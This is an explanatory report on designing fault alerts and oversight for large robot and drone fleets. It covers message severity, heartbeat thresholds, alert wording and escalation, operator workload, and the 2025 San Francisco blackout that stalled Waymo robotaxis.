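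A message's severity can also change when it passes between programs. An older version of MAVSDK, a library for writing drone software, recognised only three levels and marked everything else as information, the lowest of the three. A message at MAVLink's highest level, emergency, would therefore have appeared as information. MAVLink's own levels are also confusing. Docs.rs' *Enum mavlink::asluav::MavSeverity* ranks "alert" above "critical", but describes an alert as an error in a non-critical system and a critical message as a failure in a primary system.

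VDA 5050's error levels mostly describe whether the robot can keep working, not how dangerous the fault is. A carrier that tries to pick up a missing box reports a critical error because it cannot finish its order. If carrier 117 kept driving on its worn brakes, it would report an urgent error at most, so a screen sorted by error level would list the missing box first. Fleet control should therefore prioritize errors by the hazard each type indicates and use the robot's reported level only for unknown types.

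Summaries can also hide a fault. If 199 of 200 carriers are fine and one has no brakes, a summary of "fleet health 99.5 percent" looks excellent. ROS 2 usually gives a group the highest level among its members, which avoids this problem but doesn't scale to a large fleet. If each of 500 robots independently has a minor warning 1 percent of the time, at least one has a warning 99.3 percent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), so the summary almost always shows a warning. It is more useful to show the number of robots at each level and list the most serious faults by name.

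A robot can't report a broken link over that same link. VDA 5050 handles this with a "last will", a message that each robot leaves with the message broker when it connects. The broker publishes this message if the connection ends unexpectedly. The message's timestamp dates from before the break, so the control station should show when the notice arrived instead. If the link between the broker and fleet control fails, no last will gets through, so fleet control has to monitor that link itself.

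### Why "no errors received" does not mean "healthy"

A robot may be silent because it is healthy or because part of the alert channel has broken. VDA 5050 also lets a hibernating robot stop sending state messages while it stays connected. If the screen shows every silent robot as green, a robot in very bad condition may look healthy, and the operator has no reason to check it.

The control station should show "healthy" only when a recent message confirms that the relevant checks ran and found nothing. Otherwise it should show "unknown" and the time of the last report. In *How to disable timeout in diagnostics aggregator?*, a developer had reduced traffic by making a ROS system send only errors, and asked why components without errors now appeared as stale. The display was right, because without OK messages it can't distinguish a working component from a dead one. ROS also has a setting that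 removes silent components from the display. This suits parts that people routinely unload, but for brakes it would hide a failure.

Old values can also mislead. A reading of "Battery 62 percent" may be badly wrong if the carrier last reported an hour ago. Software can calculate a value's age from the sender's timestamp, as ROS's *diagnostic_topic_monitor* does, but old data will look recent if the robot's clock runs fast. The control station should therefore also record when each message arrives. Once a value reaches a set age, the station should grey it out and show its age next to it.

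Designers also have to decide what status a group should show when one of its components goes silent. Until recently, the ROS 2 aggregator showed a group as in error if some but not all of its components were silent. Timple (2025), in *Feature/report stale if one stale*, objected that this produced an error when no component had reported one. Since a release in May 2026, the aggregator shows the group as stale if one component is silent, according to ROS's *Package Summary*. This is more accurate, but a control station that raises alerts only for "error" could stop reporting silent components after the update.

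### How many missed heartbeats mean a lost robot?

A heartbeat is useful only if it stops when the robot stops working. MAVLink's documentation advises against sending heartbeats from a separate part of the program that keeps running when other parts fail. VDA warns fleet control not to use the broker's connection notice to check a robot's health, because a carrier's network software can stay connected after its navigation has crashed. Open Robotics likewise says that ROS diagnostics are not designed for this purpose, because messages may go missing or contain old data.

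Robots also need to detect a failed control station. According to MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, the library normally keeps sending heartbeats to the drone even if the application using it has frozen. An optional watchdog stops the heartbeats unless the application regularly confirms that it is running. The watchdog is off by default, so operators need to switch it on if their drones should react to a frozen control station.

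The next choice is how many missing heartbeats to accept. Suppose 500 robots each send one message a second, and each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, independently of the others. The software wrongly declares a robot lost when one message arrives and the next k do not. For N robots sending f messages a second with loss probability p:

false losses per second = N × f × (1 − p) × pᵏ

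With three misses, this is 500 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.45 a second, or 27 a minute.

| Misses before the robot counts as lost | False losses in the fleet | Time to notice a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 a minute | 2 to 3 s |
| 4 | 2.7 a minute | 3 to 4 s |
| 5 | 16 an hour | 4 to 5 s |
| 6 | 1.6 an hour | 5 to 6 s |

Raising the limit from three missed messages to six delays detection by about three seconds and removes 99.9 percent of the false losses. A limit that works for one drone can be much too low for a fleet. With a limit of four, a single drone would produce a false loss about every three hours, but 500 drones would produce nearly three a minute.

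The software can also respond in two stages. After three misses, there is still a 90 percent chance that the next message will arrive, so the control station could grey out the robot at that point and raise an alert only after six.

VDA 5050 allows much slower reporting, with up to 30 seconds between state messages. If fleet control waited for three missing messages, it could take 90 seconds to detect that a stationary carrier had failed. A moving carrier normally sends messages more often, because each route point it passes triggers one. Manufacturers can also specify a shorter interval.

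### Real losses come in clusters

Radio messages rarely get lost independently. Suppose that once an hour, each carrier drives through a 12-metre stretch between steel racks where the radio does not work. At 1.5 metres per second this takes 8 seconds, so eight messages in a row go missing. The average loss rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but the software makes 500 more false reports of lost carriers an hour, whether the limit is three missed messages or six. A limit of ten would reduce these extra reports to about 14 an hour, but the software would take four seconds longer to notice a dead carrier than with a limit of six.

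Designers should therefore measure both the average loss and how long the gaps last before setting a limit. Improving radio coverage may be better than accepting a slow alert. Fleet control can also allow for known dead spots by raising an alert only if a carrier fails to reappear on time. If the network resends lost messages, as it usually does under VDA 5050, they tend to arrive late and in bunches, so a simple timeout can also falsely report a robot as lost.

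Messages from many robots can also be lost at once, as happened in Melbourne. If losses were independent, the last three messages would be missing from an average of only 0.5 of the 500 robots at any moment. If messages from 80 robots stop at once, a single group alert should name the equipment they share, such as a Wi-Fi access point.

A fault can also break the communication link. A drone that tips over may point its antenna away from the control station, and one that falls into water loses radio contact. Reports are then most likely to be lost when the operator most needs them, so the average loss rate from normal flights will underestimate losses during a fault.

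### Robots that relay messages for one another

In some swarms, only the nearest robots can reach the control station, and the others pass their messages from robot to robot. If each hop loses 10 percent of messages independently, 90 percent arrive after one hop but only 59 percent after five (0.9⁵). With a limit of six misses, a robot one hop away would be falsely reported lost about once every 13 days. A robot five hops away would be falsely reported lost every six minutes, and would need a limit of about 15 misses to match the nearer robot's rate. The limit should depend on the number of hops, or the relays should confirm and resend each message.

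Relaying also adds delay. If each relay forwards messages only once a second, four relays add two seconds on average and up to four. Relays should forward alerts immediately. The robots that Walker and colleagues simulated moved at half a metre per second, so with a 10-second delay a moving robot could be 5 metres from its position on the screen. Participants covered a third less of the target-rich areas per second than without a delay. Every robot in that experiment had the same delay, but relaying delays some robots' messages more than others'. The screen then combines positions from different moments and may show a gap in the formation that doesn't exist.

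The control station usually loses contact first with the most distant robots and with any that depend on a single relay. In a search, these may be the robots exploring new ground, where trouble is most likely. If a relay serving twelve robots fails, all twelve go silent, even if nothing is wrong with them. Software with a record of the relay routes can identify the relay as the probable cause and mark the status of the twelve robots as unknown. Relays near the control station carry the most traffic, which drains their batteries faster, so they need early low-battery alerts.

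Averages become misleading when some robots in the swarm stop reporting. If 28 of 40 robots report and all 28 are fine, a status of "100 percent healthy" is wrong. The display should show "28 OK, 12 not reporting" and the last known positions of those 12.

### What robots should do while out of contact

Robots need instructions in advance for what to do if they lose contact. Under VDA 5050, fleet control releases a carrier's route in stages, and a carrier that loses contact continues to the last released point. The length of the released route therefore limits how far it can go unsupervised. At 1.5 metres per second, a carrier with 15 metres released stops after 10 seconds, while one with 90 metres could drive for a minute. Releasing shorter stretches is safer but causes more unnecessary stops when the radio briefly fails.

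VDA 5050 also lets fleet control put an expiry time on permission to leave the planned path, for example to drive around an obstacle. When the permission expires, the robot either returns to its path or stops and waits for a person, whichever fleet control specified in advance. Expiring permissions suit any action that becomes risky without supervision, because they end without a message to the robot.

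A frozen control station can cut off a whole fleet, so the response must also be safe if every robot carries it out at once. A mass return in Melbourne would probably not have been safe. The operator should also know the planned response, so that the control station can show where a silent robot is probably going. While out of contact, each robot should keep checking itself for faults, record its findings with timestamps, and keep trying to reconnect.

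### Delivering stored reports after reconnection

A robot that reconnects after ten minutes may have dozens of old reports to send. If it sends them in order, the report of a current fault may have to wait behind reports of faults that have already ended. MAVLink's event system has a mild form of this problem. Each event has a sequence number, so a control station that receives events 41 and 45 can request the three in between. One widely used program for receiving events requests missing events one at a time. It discards newer events that arrive out of order and requests them again later.

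For one drone this may take a second. If 400 drones reconnect at once with 20 old events each, the control station has to collect 8,000 events. On a shared link that carries 200 events a second, this takes 40 seconds, which is about the whole response time budget in Melbourne.

Storage is limited too. PX4, an open-source autopilot, keeps only the latest 20 events. If a drone produces an event every ten seconds, the stored events cover just over three minutes. The oldest events are lost first, and they may include the original cause.

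VDA 5050 has the opposite weakness. The first state message after reconnection lists every active error, which the operator needs first, but leaves out errors that have ended. If a carrier entered and left a closed zone while out of contact, the message won't list that error, and nobody will learn that a person there might have been in danger.

A good system sends both the current state and the history, in this order:

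1. The robot's current state and all active faults, with the time each began.
2. Past events that still require action, such as the entry into the closed zone.
3. Everything else, sent slowly in the background and written straight to the log.

Designers can give each message type its own rule. A new position report can replace an old one, but an alert should stay in the queue until the control station confirms receipt. ArduPilot's *Andruav Messages Type*, which documents a drone protocol, includes such a rule and marks error reports as messages the system must not discard.

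When a carrier regains contact after 12 minutes, the operator might see a single alert: "Carrier 117 back in contact at 10:52. Stopping distance 1.4 m since 10:49 (limit 1.0 m). Entered closed zone B at 10:45 for 20 seconds. Check the zone." A wheel slip that began and ended at 10:43 goes to the log instead. When many robots reconnect together, each should send its current state immediately but wait a random time before sending its history, so the old reports don't overload the link again.

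## Presenting alerts to a person who watches many robots

An operator can miss a report that reaches the control station intact, because they may be looking at another hall or freeing another robot. In Melbourne, for example, the screen showed the wind speed and dozens of position errors before the drones left the launch area. Whether the operator notices and responds depends on how urgent an alert looks and sounds, where it appears, what information it contains and what the system does if nobody answers.

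### How much alerts help

In 2011, Chien and colleagues compared supervising robot teams with and without alarms. Thirty people with no experience of controlling robots each oversaw six simulated robots that searched an office building for victims. Sometimes a robot got stuck and the participant had to steer it free. Each participant did three 15-minute sessions: one without alarms, one with a panel showing the condition of every robot, and one with a panel showing a single alarm at a time. To signal an alarm, a tile turned yellow and showed a few words about the problem.

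Lewis and colleagues reported in a 2014 paper that with the full panel, stuck robots waited a total of 933 seconds for the participant to select them, compared with 1,210 seconds without alarms. Participants also got to robots with a victim in view 16 percent sooner, perhaps because they spent less time looking for stuck robots. But they found no more victims, covered no more ground and reported no lower workload. The paper is unclear about whether alarms affected how long people then took to mark a victim on the map. Its text gives 17.6 seconds with alarms and 14.9 without, but its summary table shows a shorter time with alarms.

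*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, also varied the number of robots. Its 22 participants, mostly students, watched three or six simulated robots follow planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, a randomly chosen robot veered off its path by 15 degrees. Unless the participant sent it back within six seconds, it then either corrected itself or stopped. In half of the sessions, an orange icon in a list beside the map marked each robot that had veered off. In the other half, participants had to spot these robots on the map, although a red icon still marked robots that had stopped. Each of the four combinations (three or six robots, with or without the orange icon) lasted two and a half minutes.

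The analysis covers 21 people and excludes one who chose not to intervene. With six robots, participants reacted about 2.1 seconds faster when they had the orange icon, and the median number of stopped robots fell from two to zero. With three robots, they reacted one second faster and the number of stops did not change significantly. Early warnings seem to matter more when there are more robots to watch. Participants earned points for every second a robot stayed on its path, and with six robots the icon added only about 172 points out of a possible 9,000.

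The alerts in both experiments were small coloured marks on a screen participants were already watching. A stronger signal might well have a larger effect on operators who are looking elsewhere.

### Urgency levels

Aviation has a well-developed system for signalling urgency. The US rule for large transport aeroplanes, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond. It does not apply to robot fleets, but the levels are easy to adapt:

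| Level | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | A person is in a robots-only zone and one nearby carrier has not confirmed that it has stopped |
| Caution | Immediately | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow | Ten carriers in one hall have slipped and slowed down |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green | A battery is below 20 percent and no charger is free |

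The alert level depends on both how bad the fault is and what the operator still has to do. If every carrier near the person has stopped, the operator only has to check that the zone is clear before restarting them, so a caution is enough. If one carrier does not confirm its stop, the alert becomes a warning. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance on complying with the rule, likewise allows an alert to move to a higher level in certain phases of flight.

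A fleet's designers also have to account for the number of robots. Damoda's blue error boxes were roughly equivalent to advisories, an alert level that suits one drone out of position but not 85 at once. For such cases, the guidance offers the collector message, which replaces several individual messages when the crew should respond differently to the combination. For example, an aircraft that loses two hydraulic systems needs a different procedure from one that loses a single system, so the display holds back the individual messages to keep the crew from following the wrong procedure.

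Advisories fit fleets less well. The FAA recommends putting them where pilots are expected to look periodically, but an operator who manages by exception may not look there for an hour. An advisory in a fleet should therefore have a deadline. If the battery problem leaves 20 minutes to act, the software could show a silent advisory for the first 10 minutes and then raise it to a caution.

Alert colours also lose their meaning if designers use them for other things. The FAA rule limits the use of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck for anything other than alerts. A fleet map that colours carriers red, amber and green by customer or battery level will make a red alert hard to find.

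### Sight, sound and touch

Under the FAA rule, warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two of sight, sound and touch. With both a tone and a banner, an operator who is looking away or working in a noisy room may still notice the alert. Advisories normally use only one sense.

Drone pilots seem to want the same. In *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling*, Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) from Saarland University and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence asked 55 pilots to describe critical situations. The pilots described 154, most often collisions, pilot errors and lost signals. Eight other pilots then designed alerts for four situations: an approaching tree, a bird of prey, a drone drifting out of range and a failing battery. They worked on a printed picture of a control station with nine camera views and a map, and could try out sounds, a speech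 program and smartwatch vibrations.

All 32 designs combined sight and sound, and 22 added vibration. Colour appeared in 26, a beep in 23, icons in 21, spoken words in 19, and a frame around the affected drone's camera view or map position in 18. All eight pilots wanted the signal to change with the urgency of the situation. The researchers did not measure whether these alerts worked. The designs may also combine signals partly because people who have just tried three kinds are inclined to use all three.

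Experiments that measured performance mostly support combining visual alerts with sound. In a 2024 simulation, 50 people monitored a team of robots on a navigation mission and answered requests that came as visual cues, nonverbal sounds or both. Combined cues helped them keep track of the situation. The type of cue mattered more when each person monitored more robots, and on measures of awareness that went beyond noticing an event. Knieriemen and colleagues cite an experiment by Gundappa and colleagues, in which novices flying one semi-autonomous drone recognised critical situations better when a sound came with an icon and a spoken message than when they heard only speech or a simple sound.

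The evidence on vibration conflicts. In *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Ezeagba (2025) had 25 people sit in a tractor cab and search the internet on one monitor while a simulated crop sprayer worked on another. In quiet, they responded faster to a visual warning with vibration than to one with sound. With tractor noise in the background, response times did not differ significantly, although one would expect noise to favour vibration. In a later test, people without farming experience responded significantly faster to the visual warning with sound. When Ezeagba tested each cue alone, people understood visual warnings best and responded to them fastest, and vibration did worst.

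There is a good case for combining visual and audible alerts, while using vibration is mainly a matter of preference. In a shared control room, vibration can alert one operator without disturbing the others, but the operator has to wear a device and keep it charged.

A sound can convey urgency but little else. FAA guidance suggests using fewer than ten distinct tones because people have trouble telling more apart, so a fleet with 40 kinds of fault can't give each its own. The guidance suggests one tone for warnings and another for cautions. It also recommends playing one sound at a time and letting a more urgent one interrupt it. A tone may start 20 to 30 decibels above the background noise, or at 65 to 75 decibels in a control room with 45 decibels of noise. It should rise to that level over 20 to 30 milliseconds to avoid startling people.

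Some hazards, such as windshear or approaching ground, leave a pilot no time to hear a tone, find a message and read it. For these, the FAA recommends a voice or a tone that identifies the specific danger, together with a message directly in the pilot's view. A pilot can follow a spoken "Pull up" without looking at anything else.

### Where the alert appears

Warnings and cautions should appear in the same place on the screen whichever part of the fleet the operator is viewing. The FAA recommends putting a cockpit's general warning and caution lights in each pilot's main field of view and grouping the related messages in one area. The lights should cover at least one degree of the pilot's view, or about 1.2 centimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away. Letter height should be at least 1/200 of the viewing distance, which is 3.5 millimetres on that screen and 2 centimetres on a wall display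 four metres away.

The operator also needs to find the robot that an alert refers to. Bahodi and colleagues put the warning icons in a list and the robots on a map, so participants had to look back and forth between them. Five participants suggested showing warnings directly on the map, and four complained that sending a robot back took too many steps. Bahodi and colleagues recommend against separating warnings from the map, but they did not test an alternative. A banner on every page, with a frame around the affected robots on the map, would combine both approaches.

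If a screen can't fit every alert, it should show how many are out of view and how urgent they are, as FAA guidance recommends. In Melbourne, where most of the error boxes did not fit, a line reading "65 more drones with errors" would have taken little space.

### Wording

Under FAA guidance, a message gives the general system, the specific part and the problem, in that order. For example, "HYD L FAIL" means that the left hydraulic system has failed. Pilots can use such short messages because they have trained on them and have a checklist for each. Robot operators may have had much less training, so their messages need ordinary words.

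The guidance also warns against alerts that crews could misread dangerously, for example by mistaking a fire in one engine for a fire in another. Such a mistake is easier to make with 200 carriers. An operator who reads "carrier 117" may select 171, and cannot tell from either number where the carrier is. A clear message gives the problem, the robot or number of robots, and the place, such as "Brakes worn, carrier 117, aisle 14" or "Wheel slip, 10 of 60 carriers, north hall". Including the total shows the operator whether ten slipping carriers are nearly all of the group or a small part of it.

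An alert should state the cause first if the software knows it, but it should not present a guess as a fact. If satellite positioning or magnetic interference could also explain the errors, "85 drones out of position, cause unknown" is better than a confident but wrong diagnosis, which might lead the operator to fix the wrong thing.

### Evidence and suggested actions

Evidence attached to an alert helps the operator decide faster whether to believe it. An alert about worn brakes would include the measured stopping distance, the limit and the age of the measurement. For a person in a closed zone, the alert would include the camera image that triggered it. In the earlier example of 1,000 robots, dismissing false alarms took half of the operator's time. If a picture in the alert cut the time for each one from 30 seconds to ten, false alarms would take up ten minutes an hour instead of 30.

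Suggesting an action can also help. In *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance*, Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues (2024) extended their earlier simulation-based alerts with suggestions for which task to give each robot. In their experiment, people who supervised a robot team with this support made better and faster decisions and achieved more in the mission, without much training. People who trusted automation more did better with the alerts, and agreeable and conscientious people gained the most.

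That trust could lead an operator to follow a wrong suggestion, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Showing the evidence next to the suggestion gives the operator a chance to notice a mistake, though someone with ten seconds to act may not read the evidence. A suggestion also has to suit the current situation. "Return all drones", for example, would have been dangerous in Melbourne.

The alert should ideally include a button that carries out the action. A "hold all" button would have spared the Melbourne pilot the failed first command, because it works without selecting drones first. FAA guidance is more cautious and suits trained crews. Under it, the alert should lead the crew to the correct checklist, which some systems open automatically.

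### Acknowledgement

Acknowledging an alert should silence the sound without removing the message. Under the FAA rule, crews can acknowledge and suppress the attention-getting signals of warnings and cautions unless the signals must be continuous. The message must disappear when the condition ends. Under FAA guidance, crews who clear it earlier should be able to call it back.

An acknowledgement only shows that somebody clicked, so the control station should separately track whether the operator has acknowledged the alert, whether they have given a command and whether the condition has ended. It could show "acknowledged 3 minutes ago, no action yet" beside a blocked aisle, so that a colleague taking over the shift doesn't assume somebody is dealing with it.

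Designers of a group alert also have to decide when it should sound again as the problem spreads. In Melbourne, the number of drones with errors rose from 45 to 123 in half a minute. If the pilot had acknowledged an alert at 45, the software should have sounded it again well before the total reached 123, but repeating it for every additional drone would have produced 78 interruptions in 30 seconds. The software could instead repeat the alert each time the number of affected robots doubles or the problem reaches another hall.

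Damoda's pop-ups are hard to miss, but pilots must click to acknowledge them before they can send the hold command. Under FAA guidance, an alert sound should not be so intrusive that it interferes with the required action, and the same principle applies to pop-ups. A banner that stays visible but leaves the controls usable would probably be safer, and would be less likely to teach pilots to dismiss every pop-up by reflex.

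### Escalation if nobody responds

The FAA recommends that warnings and cautions appear simultaneously at both pilots' stations in a two-pilot aircraft. A fleet operator, however, may be working alone or away from the desk, so the system needs a rule for when to strengthen the signal, call somebody else or start an automatic safe response.

One pilot in Knieriemen and colleagues' study suggested adding vibration if there was no reaction to the sound and text after about ten seconds. This is one person's preference, and ten seconds may be too long or unnecessarily short. Designers can calculate the latest useful moment from the response time budget:

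latest time to call a second person = budget − time that person needs to notice, decide and act

If two carriers block each other and the time budget is five minutes, a supervisor who needs two minutes to respond should be called within three minutes. In Melbourne, the estimated budget was 38 seconds. The software would have had to call a quick second person, who needed 20 seconds, within 18 seconds, but a slow person would have needed 48 seconds, more than the whole budget. In that case, the alert should go to both people at once, and if a safe automatic response exists, the robots should start it without waiting for either person.

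The person who gets an escalated alert also needs to know what the first recipient has done. Otherwise both may send commands to the same robots, or each may assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

### Interruption, fixation and neglect

Each alert takes attention away from something else. Lewis, Chien and colleagues reanalyzed the alarm experiment in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, measuring the distance between each robot a participant selected and the previous one. This distance was 8 percent greater with the full alarm panel than without alarms. Robots that are farther apart share fewer landmarks, so the participant may need longer to work out where the new robot is and what surrounds it. However, the difference was small and did not explain why some ways of presenting alarms worked better than others.

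Interruptions can also harm the operator's main task. In a second experiment with eight robots, people who could see every alarm at once failed to mark 15 victims who had appeared on camera, compared with 11 for people who saw one alarm at a time. The system should hold non-urgent alerts while the operator is giving a command. FAA guidance recommends holding back an alert when the distraction could cause a hazard. In a drone show, that might apply to a low-priority battery message in the seconds around take-off.

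Fixation means focusing on the robot that an alert is about, or on the alert list, and neglecting everything else. More than half of Bahodi and colleagues' participants said that when the list showed warnings, they used the map mainly to send robots back to their paths. One said they lost sight of the other robots while dealing with a warning, then returned to the list and found that another robot had gone off track. Six participants still preferred to rely on the map. The researchers did not use eye tracking, so these findings depend on what participants remembered.

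In that simulation, watching only the list was a sensible strategy because a warning appeared every time a robot veered off. A real operator who does the same will miss any fault that the software does not detect. The alarm experiment offers some evidence that people neglect robots in this way. When the panel showed one alarm at a time, participants left robots alone for 16 percent longer than without alarms. The system is meant to allow this when the robots are fine, but it can do harm if one of them has a fault that triggers no alarm.

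Operators who look around between alerts may still miss a robot that is idle or stuck. Zhou and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 novices who each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots, with three camera views per robot. For each robot activity, the researchers divided its share of the glances from one robot to the other by its share of the time, so a score above 1 means the activity attracted more glances than its duration would predict. Handling objects scored above 1, while driving and idling scored below 1. One participant reported getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover something new.

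This 2026 work did not test alerts, and participants had to talk to the robots while watching, which may have changed where they looked. But it suggests that a stuck robot does not attract attention well, so software should detect when a robot has stopped making progress instead of relying on someone to notice. The work also found considerable differences between people, especially when they watched different scenes, so a layout that suits one operator may not suit another.

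Designers could reduce neglect by keeping the map visible while an alert is open. When the operator closes the alert, the screen could briefly highlight what has changed in the rest of the fleet. Bahodi and colleagues also suggest teaching people to scan the whole display, as pilots learn to scan their instruments. These remedies are plausible, but their study did not test them.

### How well the results apply to real control rooms

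Most of these experiments used students or other novices in short simulations with frequent problems. In Bahodi and colleagues' experiment, a robot veered off every five seconds, or 720 times an hour, which is about a hundred times the alert rate in the earlier example of 100 robots. Participants expected the next problem at any moment and had no time to get bored. An operator who has seen nothing unusual for three hours may benefit more from a sound, but may also have forgotten what the alert means.

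Professional experience could change the results in either direction. Professionals may know what an unusual movement means before the software detects it, as air traffic controllers often do, and an alert would then help them less. They may also rely on habits from older equipment. Ezeagba found that farmers preferred vibration with a visual warning, while people without farming experience responded faster to sound with a visual warning. Results from students may therefore not predict which alert suits professionals better.

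Knieriemen and colleagues avoided using inexperienced participants by recruiting drone pilots, but the pilots worked on paper, and only six of the 55 in the preceding survey had ever flown several drones at once. The researchers plan to test the preferred alerts in a simulator. For now, the result that probably carries over best is that people find a faulty robot sooner when something on the screen marks it. The time saved will depend on the operators, the robots and how busy the screen is.

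### Rewriting a bad alert

Suppose the message "Error T, unit 212" appears on a drone show's control station. The pilot has to remember that T means out of position, find drone 212 among 500 and decide whether to act. If only this drone has moved a metre off its path, the pilot doesn't need to act, so the error belongs on the status display.

If the wind has pushed many drones out of position, the pilot needs a different message. With the figures from 18:30:35 in Melbourne, and treating all 85 errors as position errors, it could read:

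> WARNING: WIND ABOVE LIMIT
> Wind 9.9 m/s, limit 8 m/s (measured 1 second ago)
> 85 of 500 drones out of position, all near the launch area
> Swarm moves over the harbour in 36 seconds
> Buttons: Hold all 500 / Show drones / Silence

| Element | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Red banner with the word "warning" | The pilot must know and act immediately, which is the FAA definition of a warning |
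| A tone at the same moment | The FAA rule requires two senses, and combined cues improved awareness in the simulation with 50 people |
| The same banner on every page, with frames on the map | Bahodi and colleagues' participants concentrated on the list and lost track of the map, and pilots put frames in 18 of 32 designs |
| The wind before the position errors | The Melbourne crew saw the errors but did not connect them with the wind |
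| The measured wind, its limit and its age | The pilot can judge how serious the problem is and whether the reading is current |
| "85 of 500" and a place | One drone out of position needs no action, but 85 indicate a common cause |
| 36 seconds | This is the time left before the swarm moves, so the pilot knows how long they have to decide |
| A button to hold all 500 drones | Alerts with suggested tasks led to faster and better decisions in Al-Hussaini and colleagues' experiment, and the Melbourne pilot lost time on a command without any drones selected |
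| A button that silences the tone but leaves the banner | The pilot can talk to the copilot without losing the message |

The copilot should get the alert at the same time as the pilot, because 36 seconds is too short to wait and see whether the pilot misses it. If the pilot silences the tone and the number of drones out of position then doubles to 170, the tone should sound again.

The hold button is right only while the swarm is near the launch area. Once the drones are over the harbour, the software should replace it with whatever action the company has planned for that phase. For a pilot who is looking up at the drones, a voice alert could say only "Wind above limit. Hold all."

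## Handling many alerts and requests at once

The rewritten wind alert works because the operator can respond for all 85 drones with one command. When each robot sends its own request, such as for permission to cross a particular junction, someone has to answer every one. Operators can then fall behind even if each message is clear and correct.

### How many robots one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. The usual estimate compares neglect time, for which a robot can be left alone, with interaction time, which the operator then needs to set it right:

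fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

After helping one robot, the operator can help others for the length of that robot's neglect time. If a robotaxi needs an answer once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the operator can help 3,600 ÷ 30 = 120 other cars in between, for a fan-out of 121 counting the first car.

In practice the number is lower, because two robots may need help at the same moment and one has to wait. A common correction adds the average wait to the interaction time, because the robot does no useful work during either. With an average wait of 30 seconds, the fan-out drops to 61. Operators also lose track of each robot while they help the others. If it takes 15 seconds to work out where a car is and what surrounds it, each interaction takes 45 seconds and the fan-out is 81, even without any waiting.

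In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out that fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage, varies so widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that a universal number would be impractical. A regulator therefore can't judge whether Waymo has enough agents from its ratio of about 43 cars per agent alone. The regulator would also need to know how often the cars send requests and how long agents take to answer them, on both normal and very bad days.

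### When the whole fleet asks at once

Suppose a company has 500 driverless vehicles on the road and six operators to answer their questions. Each moving vehicle sends one question an hour on average, and answering it takes an average of 30 seconds. The six operators can answer 720 questions an hour between them and receive just under 500, so they are busy 69 percent of the time. If questions arrive at random and answer times vary, a standard formula for call centres gives an average wait of about five seconds before an operator responds.

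Then a power cut darkens the traffic lights, and each moving vehicle asks ten questions an hour. If all 500 kept moving, they would ask 5,000, or seven times as many as the operators can answer. But the queue doesn't grow forever, because a vehicle that is waiting stands still and asks nothing more. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, make the same assumption in a simulation of two operators, in which each robot can have only one open request. The system settles when the moving vehicles ask exactly as many questions as the operators answer:

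moving vehicles × 10 = 6 × 120, so moving vehicles = 72

The other 428 are waiting. Operators are answering six of them, and 422 are in the queue.

| | Normal hour | During the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from each moving vehicle | 1 an hour | 10 an hour |
| Vehicles moving | 495 | 72 |
| Vehicles waiting, including those getting an answer | 5 | 428 |
| Questions answered | 495 an hour | 720 an hour |
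| Average time from question to answer | 35 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Share of time operators are busy | 69% | 100% |

With these figures, half of the fleet is standing still after about five minutes. Clearing the backlog takes a little over an hour after the lights come back, because the operators still have 422 old requests to answer while the vehicles that start moving again send new ones.

The age of the oldest unanswered question is a much better warning sign than the number of questions answered per hour. The operators answer 45 percent more questions an hour than usual, so a manager who tracks only their output would see a record day and could easily miss the problem.

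Being busy 69 percent of the time also leaves the operators less margin than it seems to. Six operators can keep up only if each moving vehicle sends fewer than about 1.5 requests an hour. Staffing for the average works as long as the vehicles' problems are independent, but not when a common cause makes many vehicles need help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes first ask a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. The company had introduced the checks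 as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
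| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area around a fire |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew there |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96 percent of these ended when the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that three weeks before the filing, a company representative declined to tell the commission how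 many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. One public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes behind a stopped car. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

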